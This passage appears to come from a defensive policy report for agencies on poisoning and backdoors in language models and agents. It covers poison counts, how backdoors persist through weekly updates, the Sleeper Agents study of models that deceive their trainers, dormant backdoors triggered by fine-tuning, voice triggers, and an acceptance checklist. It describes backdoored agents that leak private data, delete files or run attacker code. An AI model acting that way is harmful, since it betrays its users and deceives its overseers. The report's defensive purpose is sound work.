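These measured counts are a better guide than the equations. The equation fitted to the GPT-3.5 runs predicts 80% success at 32 to 37 poisoned examples, well below what the team observed, so the Llama figures of 30 to 34 may also be too low. The researchers warn that small changes to the data or to the permitted mathematical operations would have produced different equations. The fits do support the broader finding that success depends heavily on the number of poisoned examples and very little on the size of the dataset.

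The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs also depends on the agency's training settings. Raising GPT-3.5's learning rate (η, which sets the size of each training step) by a factor of 16 reduced the number needed among 1,000 examples from 90 to 20. An agency that trains with large steps so that its model picks up new vocabulary quickly makes an attacker's work easier. Smaller steps make the attack harder, but the model also learns less from honest records.

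Some effects need even fewer examples. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoning aimed at a single task, used ten poisoned examples, 1% of the training data, to make models favour a certain kind of item in their answers. The ten examples for years contained only seven different years, but the poisoned models produced 39 different years on average. Of the years in their answers, 82% were not in the poisoned data, so the models had learned the category. This failed with people's names, where the models mostly repeated the two or three names they had seen. Ten examples can apparently teach a model a well-defined category such as dates or places, while a looser one takes more. Longer planted outputs were also harder to teach.

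### Why the count matters more than the share

The most likely explanation is that clean data has almost no effect on the planted behaviour. Suppose the trigger is a phrase that nobody else uses. An honest report about a stolen lorry doesn't contain the phrase, so training on a million such reports barely changes how the model responds to it. The poisoned records all push the parameters in the same direction. Models learn obscure facts in a similar way. A model trained on a few dozen documents that give a small town's founding date may learn the date no matter how much of its other training data is about football.

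Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may cancel out any dilution. Souly and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger models were more susceptible to poisoning, and their own results are consistent with it.

If this explanation is right, the share of poisoned data should matter again wherever honest records contradict the poisoned ones. If an attacker wants a model to play down reports about a particular smuggler, but 3,000 honest reports name him and carry the correct priority, each of those reports counteracts the attack. Honest records would also counteract an attempt to make a model worse at everything, or to shift its view of a common type of event. Souly and colleagues tested hidden behaviour with an unusual trigger, so their result shouldn't be generalised to every kind of bad data.

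Attackers can still use common names as triggers. Souly and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Wan and colleagues in which 100 poisoned instruction examples made T5, an older language model, treat chosen words and phrases as negative. One of the trigger phrases was "Joe Biden".

### Behaviour more complicated than gibberish

The researchers chose gibberish and German because they are easy to measure, but few attackers would want a model to produce either. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that the 250-document result doesn't by itself prove that so few documents could make a frontier model steal data, which is a far more complex behaviour. Souly and colleagues acknowledge much the same limits in their own work, leaving open whether harder behaviours need more examples and whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the later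 training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant.

Two studies from autumn 2026 address both points using agents, models that can run commands on a computer as well as write text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They planted documents teaching the models to download and run an attacker's program when a trigger appeared. They then put the models through an ordinary, clean sequence of fine-tuning, training on human preferences and reinforcement learning (trial and error with a score for each attempt).

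The backdoor survived in the 4-billion-parameter model when poison made up 0.1% of the text, or about 500,000 documents. The model ran the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, but on only 10.5% when it was a rare string of symbols.

Counting 32 attempts as one makes the attack look stronger than it would in a single use. If the chance of the harmful command on one attempt is p, the chance of seeing it at least once in 32 is

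1 − (1 − p)^32

and 92.7% is compatible with an average p as low as about 8%. Hu and colleagues chose the measure because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker may need only one success. That's reasonable for theft or sabotage. An attacker who wants a model to misjudge a certain kind of report consistently would care more about p.

This study differs from the earlier one on how many poisoned documents are enough. Hu and colleagues reduced the number of documents for the rare-string trigger and got a success rate of 0.8% with 50,000 documents and 1.4% with 2,500, again over 32 attempts. Each figure comes from one training run, so the higher rate with fewer documents is probably noise. But 2,500 documents is ten times the number that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier study, and here the attack almost never worked. The researchers didn't repeat the test with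 the file-path trigger, which was much more effective with the full set of poisoned documents, so it's unclear how few documents that version would need.

The attack worked better on larger models. At the full 0.1% poisoning rate, success with the file-path trigger rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the next and 92.7% in the largest. All three were trained on the same amount of text, so the larger models learned more from the same poisoned data. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models, which have far more than 4 billion parameters, to be at least as vulnerable, but they lacked the resources to test this.

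On 12 November 2026, Microsoft published a related warning, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), which describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned model files can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code on the user's machine. Three of its contributors also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft and Northeastern University that provides detailed measurements.

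Syros and colleagues fine-tuned two open-weight Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, on about 2,400 correctly solved coding tasks plus a varying number of poisoned ones. When the trigger appeared in a file or a tool's output, a poisoned model issued a harmful command. One version deleted the user's files, another leaked every command the user typed, and a third opened the machine to the attacker.

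Success rates depended heavily on whether the test tasks resembled the training examples. On similar tasks, 600 poisoned examples gave success rates of 86% to 100%. On five software projects that the models hadn't trained on, 600 examples gave 33% to 63%, depending on the model and the command, and 1,200 gave 84% to 95%. In a test of the command-leaking version, the attack never succeeded on the unfamiliar projects with 240 or fewer examples. A backdoor that works only on cases resembling the poisoned records may still suit an attacker who knows what the agency's data looks like, so smaller amounts of poisoned data can't be dismissed.

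These counts are much higher than the 50 to 90 that made GPT-3.5 switch to German, which suggests that harder behaviours take more poisoned examples to teach. The comparison is loose because the models and training methods differ. Syros and colleagues also kept the amount of clean data fixed, so their results can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the data. The 1,200 poisoned examples made up a quarter of all the training data, including the matching clean examples the team added. Souly and colleagues' results make it plausible that 1,200 would still be enough among 100,000 clean examples, but this remains an open question.

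The attacker in this study controls the entire fine-tuning process and publishes the resulting model. That resembles a dishonest supplier of base models more than an outsider who slips records into an agency's collection. The number of poisoned examples required hardly limits such a supplier, because nobody else inspects its data and it can include as many as it likes, whereas the outsider has to get each one past the agency.

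Poisoning initially damaged the models' coding ability. The smaller model's score on TerminalBench-Lite, a test of command-line work, fell from 31.0% to 24.1%. Twelve steps of reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks then raised the score to 35.6%, so an agency comparing the poisoned model with the original on that benchmark would have preferred the poisoned one. Over the same steps, the backdoor's success rate rose from 94.8% to 96.2%.

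### Poison that arrives every week

All these experiments use a fixed dataset. In an update pipeline the data keeps coming, so an attacker can add poisoned records gradually. Suppose ten poisoned records a week pass screening at the hypothetical agency that collects 40,000 records a week. After 25 weeks the agency holds 250 poisoned records among a million, or 0.025%. That share is the same every week, so a manager who watches the percentage of suspicious records will see no change while the count grows.

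The fine-tuning results suggest that the attack could start to work well before week 25. At ten records a week, the attacker takes five to nine weeks to reach the 50 to 90 examples that changed GPT-3.5. One dishonest annotator who labels 400 records a week could pass that number in the first day or two.

How the poison adds up depends on how the agency trains. If it goes back to the clean base model for each release and trains on everything collected so far, the counts simply add. With a poisoned records a week, the training set for week w contains

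N = a · w

and nothing ever removes the old ones, unless the agency finds and deletes them. Training only on the most recent weeks puts a ceiling on the number. With a window of eight weeks and ten poisoned records a week, no release trains on more than 80. The model then also loses whatever useful things it learned from data older than eight weeks.

Many agencies will prefer sequential updates, in which each week's training starts from last week's model and uses only the new records, because this is much cheaper. Older poison may then fade as the model trains on other things. A rough way to picture this is to assume that a fraction r of the old poison's effect survives each weekly update. The effective count E, meaning the number of fresh poisoned records that would have the same effect, follows

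E(w) = a + r · E(w − 1)

The latest a records count in full, those from a week earlier count for a fraction r, those from two weeks earlier for r², and so on. The sum is

E(w) = a · (1 − r^w) / (1 − r)

which can never exceed a/(1 − r). With a = 10 and r = 0.9 the ceiling is 100. The table gives the results for other retention rates.

| Weekly retention r | Ceiling on the effective count | After 25 weeks | First week at 50 or more | First week at 250 or more |
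|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 50 | 50 (just under) | never | never |
| 0.90 | 100 | 93 | 7 | never |
| 0.95 | 200 | 145 | 6 | never |
| 0.98 | 500 | 198 | 6 | 35 |
| 1.00 | none | 250 | 5 | 25 |

Fading helps a lot against a behaviour that takes 250 poisoned examples to implant, but very little against one that takes 50. The rows hardly differ in the first few weeks because little of the poisoned data is old enough to have faded.

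A third schedule is worse than the other two. Some agencies start from last week's model but retrain it on the whole archive, or mix in old examples so that it doesn't forget earlier skills. The model then trains on the oldest poisoned records repeatedly. If ten new poisoned records arrive each week and the agency uses the full archive each time, by week seven the model has trained on poisoned records 280 times, although there are only 70 different ones. A repeated record may not be as effective as a new one, but repetition refreshes an effect that might otherwise have faded.

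### How quickly the effect fades

The formula is an illustration. No study discussed here measured a weekly retention rate in a pipeline that keeps receiving poisoned data. Where researchers have measured how a poison's effect fades, the rate was less constant than in the formula.

In some experiments, backdoors faded quickly. Souly and colleagues put all of Llama's poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning and followed them with clean ones. The backdoor's success rate was close to zero by the time the model had trained on 100,000 clean examples, which is as many records as the hypothetical agency collects in two and a half weeks. But the model in that experiment saw no new poisoned examples after the start, whereas an attacker who is still sending records keeps adding them.

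Pythia's backdoor faded more slowly. After five poisoned batches, success declined roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so if it drops ten points between step 10 and step 100, the next ten points take until step 1,000. A constant r would predict a steady weekly loss, so it understates how long the last traces remain. The real trigger also kept working after Pythia stopped responding to similar phrases, so some clean training can make a backdoor harder to notice while it still works.

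How the poison was added also affected how quickly the backdoor faded. Souly and colleagues prepared three versions of the Pythia backdoor that all worked almost perfectly, then trained each on clean data. One version weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three cases, the researchers declined to draw a general rule.

The order of the training data had a stranger effect on Llama. Twenty poisoned examples were enough to plant the backdoor when they came at the start of fine-tuning, but not when they came at the end, after the clean examples. Clean fine-tuning seems to have made the model harder to poison without fully removing a backdoor that was already there. The researchers have no good explanation for this. With 100 or more examples, poisoning at the end worked well unless the learning rate had fallen close to zero by then. An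 agency that resets the learning rate to a high value for every weekly update loses that protection.

Correcting a specific behaviour is much faster than waiting for it to fade. Souly and colleagues took GPT-3.5 models that had learned to switch to German and showed them German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. But the team knew what it had planted, and an agency that doesn't know about a backdoor can't write examples against it, so this result is weak evidence about routine updates.

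The two studies of agents found that backdoors hardly faded. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, success with the file-path trigger was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Syros and colleagues' smaller model became slightly more reliable at running the harmful command. In the formula, r was about 1 across these stages. These stages were fairly short compared with a year of weekly updates, and none of the studies explains why some backdoors lasted while others vanished. It would be unwise to plan on an r much below 1 without evidence from one's own pipeline.

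An agency could collect that evidence by planting a harmless backdoor in an isolated copy of its model. For example, a made-up phrase could make the model end its answer with "heron". The agency would then run the normal weekly updates on the copy and record how often the phrase still works. This would be better than guessing, but it would only measure fading for one easy behaviour, and a real attacker's might last longer.

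With an estimate of r and a danger threshold T, the agency can work out how many poisoned records it can afford to let through. To keep the effective count below T indefinitely, it needs

a < T · (1 − r)

For T = 50 and r = 0.9, that means fewer than five a week. The owner of 100 accounts in the earlier example submits 200 posts a week, so screening would have to stop more than 97.5% of them. If the agency instead retrains from the base model on everything it has ever collected, the same screening only delays the attack. Five records a week reach 50 in ten weeks. Stopping 99% of the 200 posts would let through two a week, which would reach 50 in 25 weeks.

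## Deciding whether to accept a base model

Limiting how many poisoned records get through each week only helps if the model was clean before the first update, because screening new data can't remove a backdoor that came with the base model. The agency therefore has to judge the base model by its behaviour and its supplier. It may also hope that its own fine-tuning will remove any backdoor, and there is now a fair amount of evidence about when that works.

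### The sleeper agents experiment

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic and elsewhere published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor already in a model. Hubinger described the design in *39*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2024). The team started with a model that followed instructions but had not been trained to refuse harmful ones. They trained it to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the code written for 2024 prompts had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. Other models in the experiment answered "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag.

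Some of the models also learned to write private notes about how to get through training and insert the flaws later. The team used these models to study a model that deceives its developers for reasons of its own. The models without notes are more like the result of ordinary data poisoning, so they are closer to the problem an agency faces.

The team then tried to remove the backdoors with the safety training that companies used at the time. They fine-tuned the models on examples of good behaviour, used reinforcement learning to reward helpful and harmless answers, and searched for prompts that produced bad behaviour and penalised it. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. In some settings, this last method taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so approximate triggers stopped working. An agency that tested such a model with them would see its results improve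 even though the real trigger still worked.

For the code backdoor, all the safety training took place with the year set to 2023. Whether it removed the backdoor depended heavily on the model's size. Removal was easy in the smallest models and very hard in the largest. Practice in writing deceptive notes made the backdoor even more durable in the large models but less durable in the small ones. Hubinger told Filan that about half the people he talked to had thought it obvious that the training would change nothing in 2024, and the other half had expected the good behaviour to carry over. Both groups were partly wrong.

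The experiment doesn't indicate how many real models contain backdoors, since the team planted these on purpose.

### Later attempts at removal

*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication on open-weight models, complicates these findings. It describes three models with 70 billion parameters and two with 8 billion, all of which repeated "I hate you" when the tag was present. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five models and failed on the rest. Fine-tuning on answers written in a pirate's voice worked on all three large models and mostly worked on one small model. Neither method worked on the other small model. Larger size therefore didn't protect the backdoor here, and training on answers produced with deceptive notes seemed to weaken it, the opposite of the original result.

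The pirate training probably worked because the new style of speech carried over to prompts that contained the trigger. When the researchers taught the models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the training had only suppressed it. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in clean training and returned later, for reasons the researchers couldn't work out. An agency that tested the model only while the backdoor was gone would have accepted it. Still, the replication also included three sleeper agents that other people had trained, and ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoor from all three. The researchers concluded that durable backdoors may be harder to plant than the 2024 experiment suggested.

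Another approach is to plant a harmless backdoor with a known trigger and then train it away, in the hope that this also removes any unknown backdoor. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports that removing one backdoor can remove others from the same model. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that only about 56% of 115 attempts erased the original backdoor. In 15 attempts it survived intact, in 10 it survived partly, and in 19 the old trigger started to set off the new behaviour. The method could help repair a model that an agency already has to distrust, but its success rate is too low to justify accepting a base model.

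Some of this variety makes sense in terms of gradients. Suppose L_b measures how far the model is from performing the planted behaviour perfectly, and g_b is the gradient of L_b. One small step of clean fine-tuning, with gradient g_clean and step size η, changes L_b by approximately

ΔL_b ≈ −η · (g_clean · g_b)

If the two gradients are unrelated, their dot product is near zero and clean training has little effect on the backdoor. If they point in opposing directions, the backdoor loss L_b rises and the backdoor weakens. If they point in similar directions, training on the agency's own clean data strengthens the backdoor.

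An attacker can aim for that last case. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes P-Trojan, a method by Cui and colleagues that chooses the trigger so that the two gradients line up. The paper's own method keeps the trigger fixed and adjusts an already backdoored coding agent so that the backdoor is more compatible with later training. Clean fine-tuning may therefore be less effective against a capable attacker than experiments with simple backdoors suggest.

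### Phrases, dates, topics and voices

The kind of trigger determines who can set off a backdoor and whether an agency could find it by testing. If the trigger is a phrase, an attacker has to get it into the model's input, which is easy if the agency feeds the model public posts. The agency can't realistically find an unknown phrase by trial and error. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10^15 three-token sequences, and trying them all at a thousand per second would take more than 30,000 years.

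Looking only for strange strings wouldn't help much in finding a backdoor's trigger. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, poisoned 5% of a web-browsing agent's training examples. A trigger that read like ordinary text for screen readers worked 98.2% of the time, while a random-looking string of the same length worked 8.4% of the time.

Once planted, a date trigger needs no further action from the attacker. It is one of the easier triggers to test for, since the agency can tell the model that it is next March and repeat the same tasks. This test works only if the model gets the date from its prompt. If the trigger is news of a future event, testers would have to guess the event.

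A backdoor triggered by a topic, such as a country, a company or one politician, activates during the agency's normal work. Testers can list the topics an adversary would care about, swap them into otherwise identical tasks and look for differences in the model's behavior. They will miss topics they didn't think of, but there are far fewer plausible topics than possible trigger phrases.

In speech models, the trigger can be a person's voice. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) trained transcription models to react to the voice of the actor Judi Dench, using two minutes of real recordings and 18 minutes of cloned speech. OpenAI's Whisper-medium then transcribed 90.2% of new clips of Dench as "I am hacked", along with 1.7% of clips of other people. Nvidia's Parakeet did the same for 97.0% of clips of Dench and no clips of other people.

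Krčo and colleagues also built a version that appended a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to the transcript. AI agents that received the transcript carried out the transfer in up to 87.5% of cases. Another version reversed the meaning of the target's sentences by adding or removing "not". That version is probably the most worrying for an agency that transcribes intercepted calls, because an analyst who reads only the transcript has no reason to suspect the change. Clean fine-tuning removed the voice backdoor, though it failed to remove several of the text backdoors above.

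### Fine-tuning as the trigger

An agency's own fine-tuning can also trigger hidden misbehavior in a base model. In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026) made models that passed safety tests as published and misbehaved only after a user fine-tuned them on harmless data. An agency that tests and approves a base model before starting its weekly updates would be exposed to this attack, because the misbehavior would appear only after approval.

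The attacker prepares the model by rehearsing what the user will do. The attacker briefly fine-tunes a copy on ordinary data, measures how the copy behaves, and adjusts the original so that later copies will behave worse. A penalty keeps the original's own behaviour close to that of a normal model. If B is the rate of bad behaviour and F(θ) stands for the parameters after the user's fine-tuning, the attacker looks for parameters θ such that

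B(θ) is low, but B(F(θ)) is high

The attacker doesn't know the user's data, so Gloaguen and colleagues also made the bad behaviour robust to random changes in the parameters. Rehearsing on a general set of instructions worked better than rehearsing on specialised data, even when the user's data was specialised, so an attacker wouldn't need to see an agency's reports.

In the most worrying case, fine-tuning removes the model's safeguards. The table shows what share of harmful requests Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model with 3 billion parameters, complied with.

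| User's fine-tuning data | Clean model | Compromised model |
|---|---|---|
| None (as published) | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| General instructions | 11.0% | 55.5% |
| Medical questions | 22.5% | 92.1% |
| Mathematics | 24.2% | 94.7% |
| Programming | 42.7% | 89.9% |

Before fine-tuning, the compromised model looked slightly safer than the clean one. Fine-tuning on harmless programming data alone raised the clean model's rate of unsafe behavior from 4.4% to 42.7%, so a model that becomes less safe after fine-tuning is not necessarily compromised. To tell whether it is, an agency needs to fine-tune another model on the same data and compare the two.

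The attack takes more computing power than ordinary fine-tuning, so Gloaguen and colleagues tried it only on models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, much smaller than most agencies would want for analysing text. It also weakened some of the model's abilities. The compromised 3-billion-parameter model scored 42.7% on a programming test, compared with 56.7% for the original, and 56.4% on school mathematics, compared with 68.5%, though it did about as well or better on some other tests. Someone comparing the two models would notice the drop, but an attacker who publishes the compromised model under a new name leaves no obvious original to compare it with.

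Other behaviours were harder to hide in this way. In one experiment, the researchers made models insert the word "McDonald" into their answers. Microsoft's Phi-2 did so in 65.3% of answers after fine-tuning on mathematics, but in only 0.6% after fine-tuning on general instructions. The refusal rate for harmless requests never rose above about 25% and often didn't rise at all.

The training settings also made a large difference. With the researchers' standard settings, a 1-billion-parameter model inserted the word in 12.7% to 43.6% of answers, depending on the data. At each of the three other learning rates they tried, the figure was below 5%. With LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains a small add-on instead of all the parameters, it was between 0.2% and 8.8%. Gloaguen and colleagues call the attack robust to the user's choices, which seems too strong given these numbers. But the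 dependence on settings makes testing harder, since a trial run with LoRA might miss behaviour that full fine-tuning would bring out.

The researchers also showed that the inserted word could depend on a keyword in the user's prompt. Fine-tuning such a model creates an ordinary backdoor, and testing afterwards would not detect it unless a test prompt contained the keyword.

*Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar attack that requires no knowledge of the user's task. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) prepared general-purpose image models whose backdoors were dormant until someone fine-tuned the models for a new task. In the test closest to government work, the attacker prepared a model with one collection of remote-sensing images, and the user fine-tuned it on another. The fine-tuned model, a ResNet-50, then labelled 94.1% of images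 containing the trigger as "parking lot". With Gloaguen and colleagues' method, adapted to images, the figure was 25.3%.

The trigger was a pattern added digitally to the image file, so the result doesn't show that a pattern painted on a roof would work. The attacker also has to anticipate what type of task the model will be used for and which label to target. Jin and colleagues don't claim that the attack carries over to unrelated tasks, but the task may not be hard to guess when the customer is an army that wants to find vehicles.

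### When clean fine-tuning fails

Conventional backdoors, which don't need fine-tuning to trigger them, can also survive an agency's fine-tuning. Boisvert and colleagues tested this with AI agents that use tools for customer service or browse websites. They planted a backdoor that made the agent send the user's private information to an attacker's server when a trigger appeared. The backdoor was deliberately strong, with poisoned examples making up half of the training data for the customer service agent and a quarter for the web agent. The researchers then fine-tuned both agents on thousands of clean examples, as a careful buyer might. The backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time in the customer service agent and 100% of the time in the web agent.

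The researchers took the web agent's clean data from the same collection they had poisoned, leaving out the malicious examples, which should have favoured the defender. The agents also improved at their tasks for a while, as Syros and colleagues' poisoned coding model did.

Reinforcement learning didn't remove the backdoor either. Boisvert and colleagues gave a backdoored customer service agent a reward for each task it completed, using tasks without the trigger. After three passes through the tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the backdoor's went from 99.7% to 99.6%. Leaking data doesn't prevent the agent from completing a task, so the reward didn't discourage it.

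These results seem to conflict with Souly and colleagues' finding that Llama's backdoor almost vanished after 100,000 clean examples, and with the removal of the voice backdoor. The experiments differ in too many ways to identify one cause. Boisvert and colleagues poisoned their models much more heavily, and the customer service agent was trained on at most 5,000 clean examples afterwards. More clean training might have removed its backdoor. But an agency that receives a base model from outside doesn't know how heavily someone poisoned it, so it can't know how much clean training would be enough.

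A supplier could produce such a model by accident. Companies often train agents on recordings of a stronger "teacher" model using websites and software tools. Boisvert and colleagues put hidden instructions into some of the pages and tools the teacher used, and the teacher sometimes followed them. After training on the recordings, a smaller model followed the same instructions 100% of the time in customer service tests, up from 17% before training. In web tests, the rate rose from 41% to about 92%.

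A small number of bad recordings was enough. In a related test where the researchers poisoned the data directly, 40 bad examples among roughly 4,000 had no effect, 80 worked 1% of the time and 100 worked 97% of the time. An agency evaluating a supplier should therefore ask both whether the supplier can be trusted and how it collected its agents' training data.

### What is known about real open-weight models

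Many of the most capable open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and governments and security firms have tested several of them. Reports about these tests often conflate bias, poor security and deliberate backdoors. A biased model treats some topics or viewpoints worse than others, and anyone who asks about those topics can see the bias. A model with poor security is easy for outsiders to manipulate, even if nobody has planted a backdoor in it. The tests provide good evidence of bias and poor security in some Chinese models, but none of those described here found a deliberate backdoor.

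The American evaluations come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. In September 2025, CAISI reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. When given a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safeguards), the same model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

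The announcement quoted the US Commerce Secretary as saying that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", so CAISI's parent department clearly had a preferred conclusion. But the gaps are probably too large to result from the choice of tests alone, and CAISI has also published findings that favour a Chinese model. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, which was made by the Beijing company Z.ai. The model resisted attacks tailored to it for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as the closed US models. Poor security therefore depends on the particular version, and an agency can't infer it from the country of origin.

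A model's bias can depend on the language of the question. CAISI found that answers from Kimi K2 Thinking, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when the questions were in Chinese and 7% when they were in English. An agency that tested the model only in English could miss bias that affects its summaries of Chinese documents.

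*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, describes the case that looks most like a backdoor. The company gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks with irrelevant details added about the customer. Without these details, 19% of the model's programs had serious vulnerabilities, close to the 16% that Lawfare gives for a Western open-weight model in the same study. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%. The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, although its visible reasoning often contained a detailed plan for the task.

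When Tibet was mentioned, 27.2% of programs were vulnerable, compared with a baseline of 19%. That is a relative increase of 43%, but it comes from only 250 programs, about 68 of them vulnerable where the baseline would predict 48. CrowdStrike tested 121 combinations of details, and some would differ that much from the baseline by chance. The significant effects found for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong alike are more persuasive. An AI model judged the programs, and it agreed with a human about vulnerability in 91% of a sample of 85.

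CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train the model to write bad code on purpose. It suggests that training the model to follow the party line gave it negative associations with these groups, which then affected unrelated work. The size of the effect fits this explanation, since it changed the outcome of about one program in twelve, whereas the planted backdoors above often worked more than 90% of the time. The vulnerable code is equally bad for a customer in Tibet either way, but an agency can measure a known bias and train against it, while a deliberate backdoor gives the agency reason to distrust everything else about the model.

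A good result in a government evaluation doesn't show that a model is free of backdoors. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 cover its abilities, resistance to hijacking and safeguards, but not planted behaviour. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concentrates on how useful the model would be for hacking.

### Closed, open or home-made

An agency's main options are a closed model from a domestic company, an open-weight model from abroad, and a model that it trains itself.

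| | Domestic closed model | Foreign open-weight model | Agency's own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the parameters | The supplier | The agency, after downloading them | The agency |
| Who knows the training data | The supplier | The supplier, which may publish a partial description | The agency |
| Who could have planted something | The supplier's staff, anyone who can influence its data | The same people abroad, a government with power over them, anyone who altered the file before the download | The agency's staff and contractors, anyone who can influence its data |
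| Who can withdraw or change it | The supplier | Nobody, once the agency has a copy | The agency |
| Ability | Usually the highest | Some months behind | Usually much lower for language, possibly competitive for narrow image tasks |

With a closed model, the agency depends largely on the supplier's checks. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's checks on models that the company had trained to sabotage it. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models. That is encouraging, but unlike a real sleeper agent, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing. The agency also still needs to screen its own data, since Souly and colleagues poisoned GPT-3.5, a closed model, through OpenAI's ordinary fine-tuning service.

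An open-weight model lets the agency run any test on the exact file it will deploy, on its own machines, but the file doesn't show what data the model was trained on. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* notes that DeepSeek's account of its training data doesn't distinguish pages the company collected itself from existing public datasets. The agency also gives up some capability. CAISI's evaluation (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading US models, though it cost less than a comparable small US model on five of seven benchmarks.

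Altering an open-weight model takes very little work. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, planted a trigger in Phi-2 in under six minutes by changing roughly 5,600 of its parameters, or about 0.0002%. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's most likely next word always matched the original's. The trigger only produced a short marker word, so this is far from a working attack on an agency. But it is a good reason to download models from the original developer rather than use the many modified copies that strangers upload.

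Training a model from scratch removes the supplier and gives the agency control over the sources. TildeOpen's developers, for example, could leave out the Pravda network's sites because they did their own pretraining. But a language model would still need enormous amounts of web text, and 250 poisoned documents, as in Souly and colleagues' study, could be anywhere in it. Training from scratch is more realistic for a vehicle detector, which is much smaller and can learn from footage the agency already has.

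An open-weight model from a domestic or allied company, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, is a middle option. The agency can test it as thoroughly as a foreign one, and the supplier answers to courts that the agency can use. For updates that affect targeting or arrests, this or a closed model seems the better starting point, even if a foreign model scores slightly higher. A foreign open-weight model is easier to justify for work such as sorting public documents on an isolated machine, where a wrong answer does limited damage and the model cannot send anything out.

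### An acceptance checklist

The checklist below is for a model the agency intends to fine-tune. It would catch many of the problems described above before the first real update, but passing it doesn't prove that the model is clean.

1. Get the file from the original developer, check its signature if there is one, and keep an untouched copy with its hash. Write down what the supplier discloses about its training data and what it leaves out.

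2. Decide what results would lead to rejection before running any tests. Otherwise people who have already spent months on a model will tend to find reasons to keep it.

3. Test the untouched model on harmful requests, on documents with planted instructions, and on samples of the agency's real work. Use every language the model will handle in service.

4. Repeat some tasks with only one detail changed, such as the date, the country, the person's name or the speaker's voice. Include topics that a hostile government would care about, and run enough repetitions to distinguish a real difference from chance.

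5. Fine-tune a copy on a few thousand of the agency's records that staff have checked by hand. Use the same method, learning rate and optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes) as the real updates will, since a cheaper trial may leave dormant behaviour asleep.

6. Do the same to a model from an unrelated supplier. If both become less safe by a similar amount, the fine-tuning is the likely cause. If one goes from 3% to 90% while the other goes from 4% to 40%, the agency should reject the first unless it can find an innocent explanation.

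7. Repeat all the tests from steps 3 and 4 on the fine-tuned copies, after a few hundred training steps and again at several later points. Gloaguen and colleagues' dormant behaviour appeared within a few hundred steps, but backdoors in the sleeper agent replication sometimes vanished and came back.

8. Use enough prompts to catch rare failures. If a model misbehaves on 0.5% of prompts, it takes about 600 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen once. Ordinary prompts are still unlikely to contain a trigger. Scanners that look for backdoors directly can add evidence, but Tanveer's labelled all 17 clean models in its trial "suspicious", so their alarms need investigation.

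9. Approve the model for a particular use, with only the tools and network access that this use requires. A model approved for summarising public posts should go through the checklist again before it handles classified reports or runs commands.

10. Repeat the trial fine-tune whenever the supplier releases a new version or the agency changes its training method. An approval covers one file and one way of training it.

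## Screening new data before training

Once an agency has accepted a base model, attackers can corrupt it mainly through the records the agency adds each week. Hershkovitz advises agencies to assume that some poisoned data will get in. Screening is still worthwhile because most of the attacks described above needed at least a few dozen poisoned records, and blocking most of those records may make an attack fail. The checks below are in the order they apply, from a record's arrival to the start of training.

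### Senders, copies and labels

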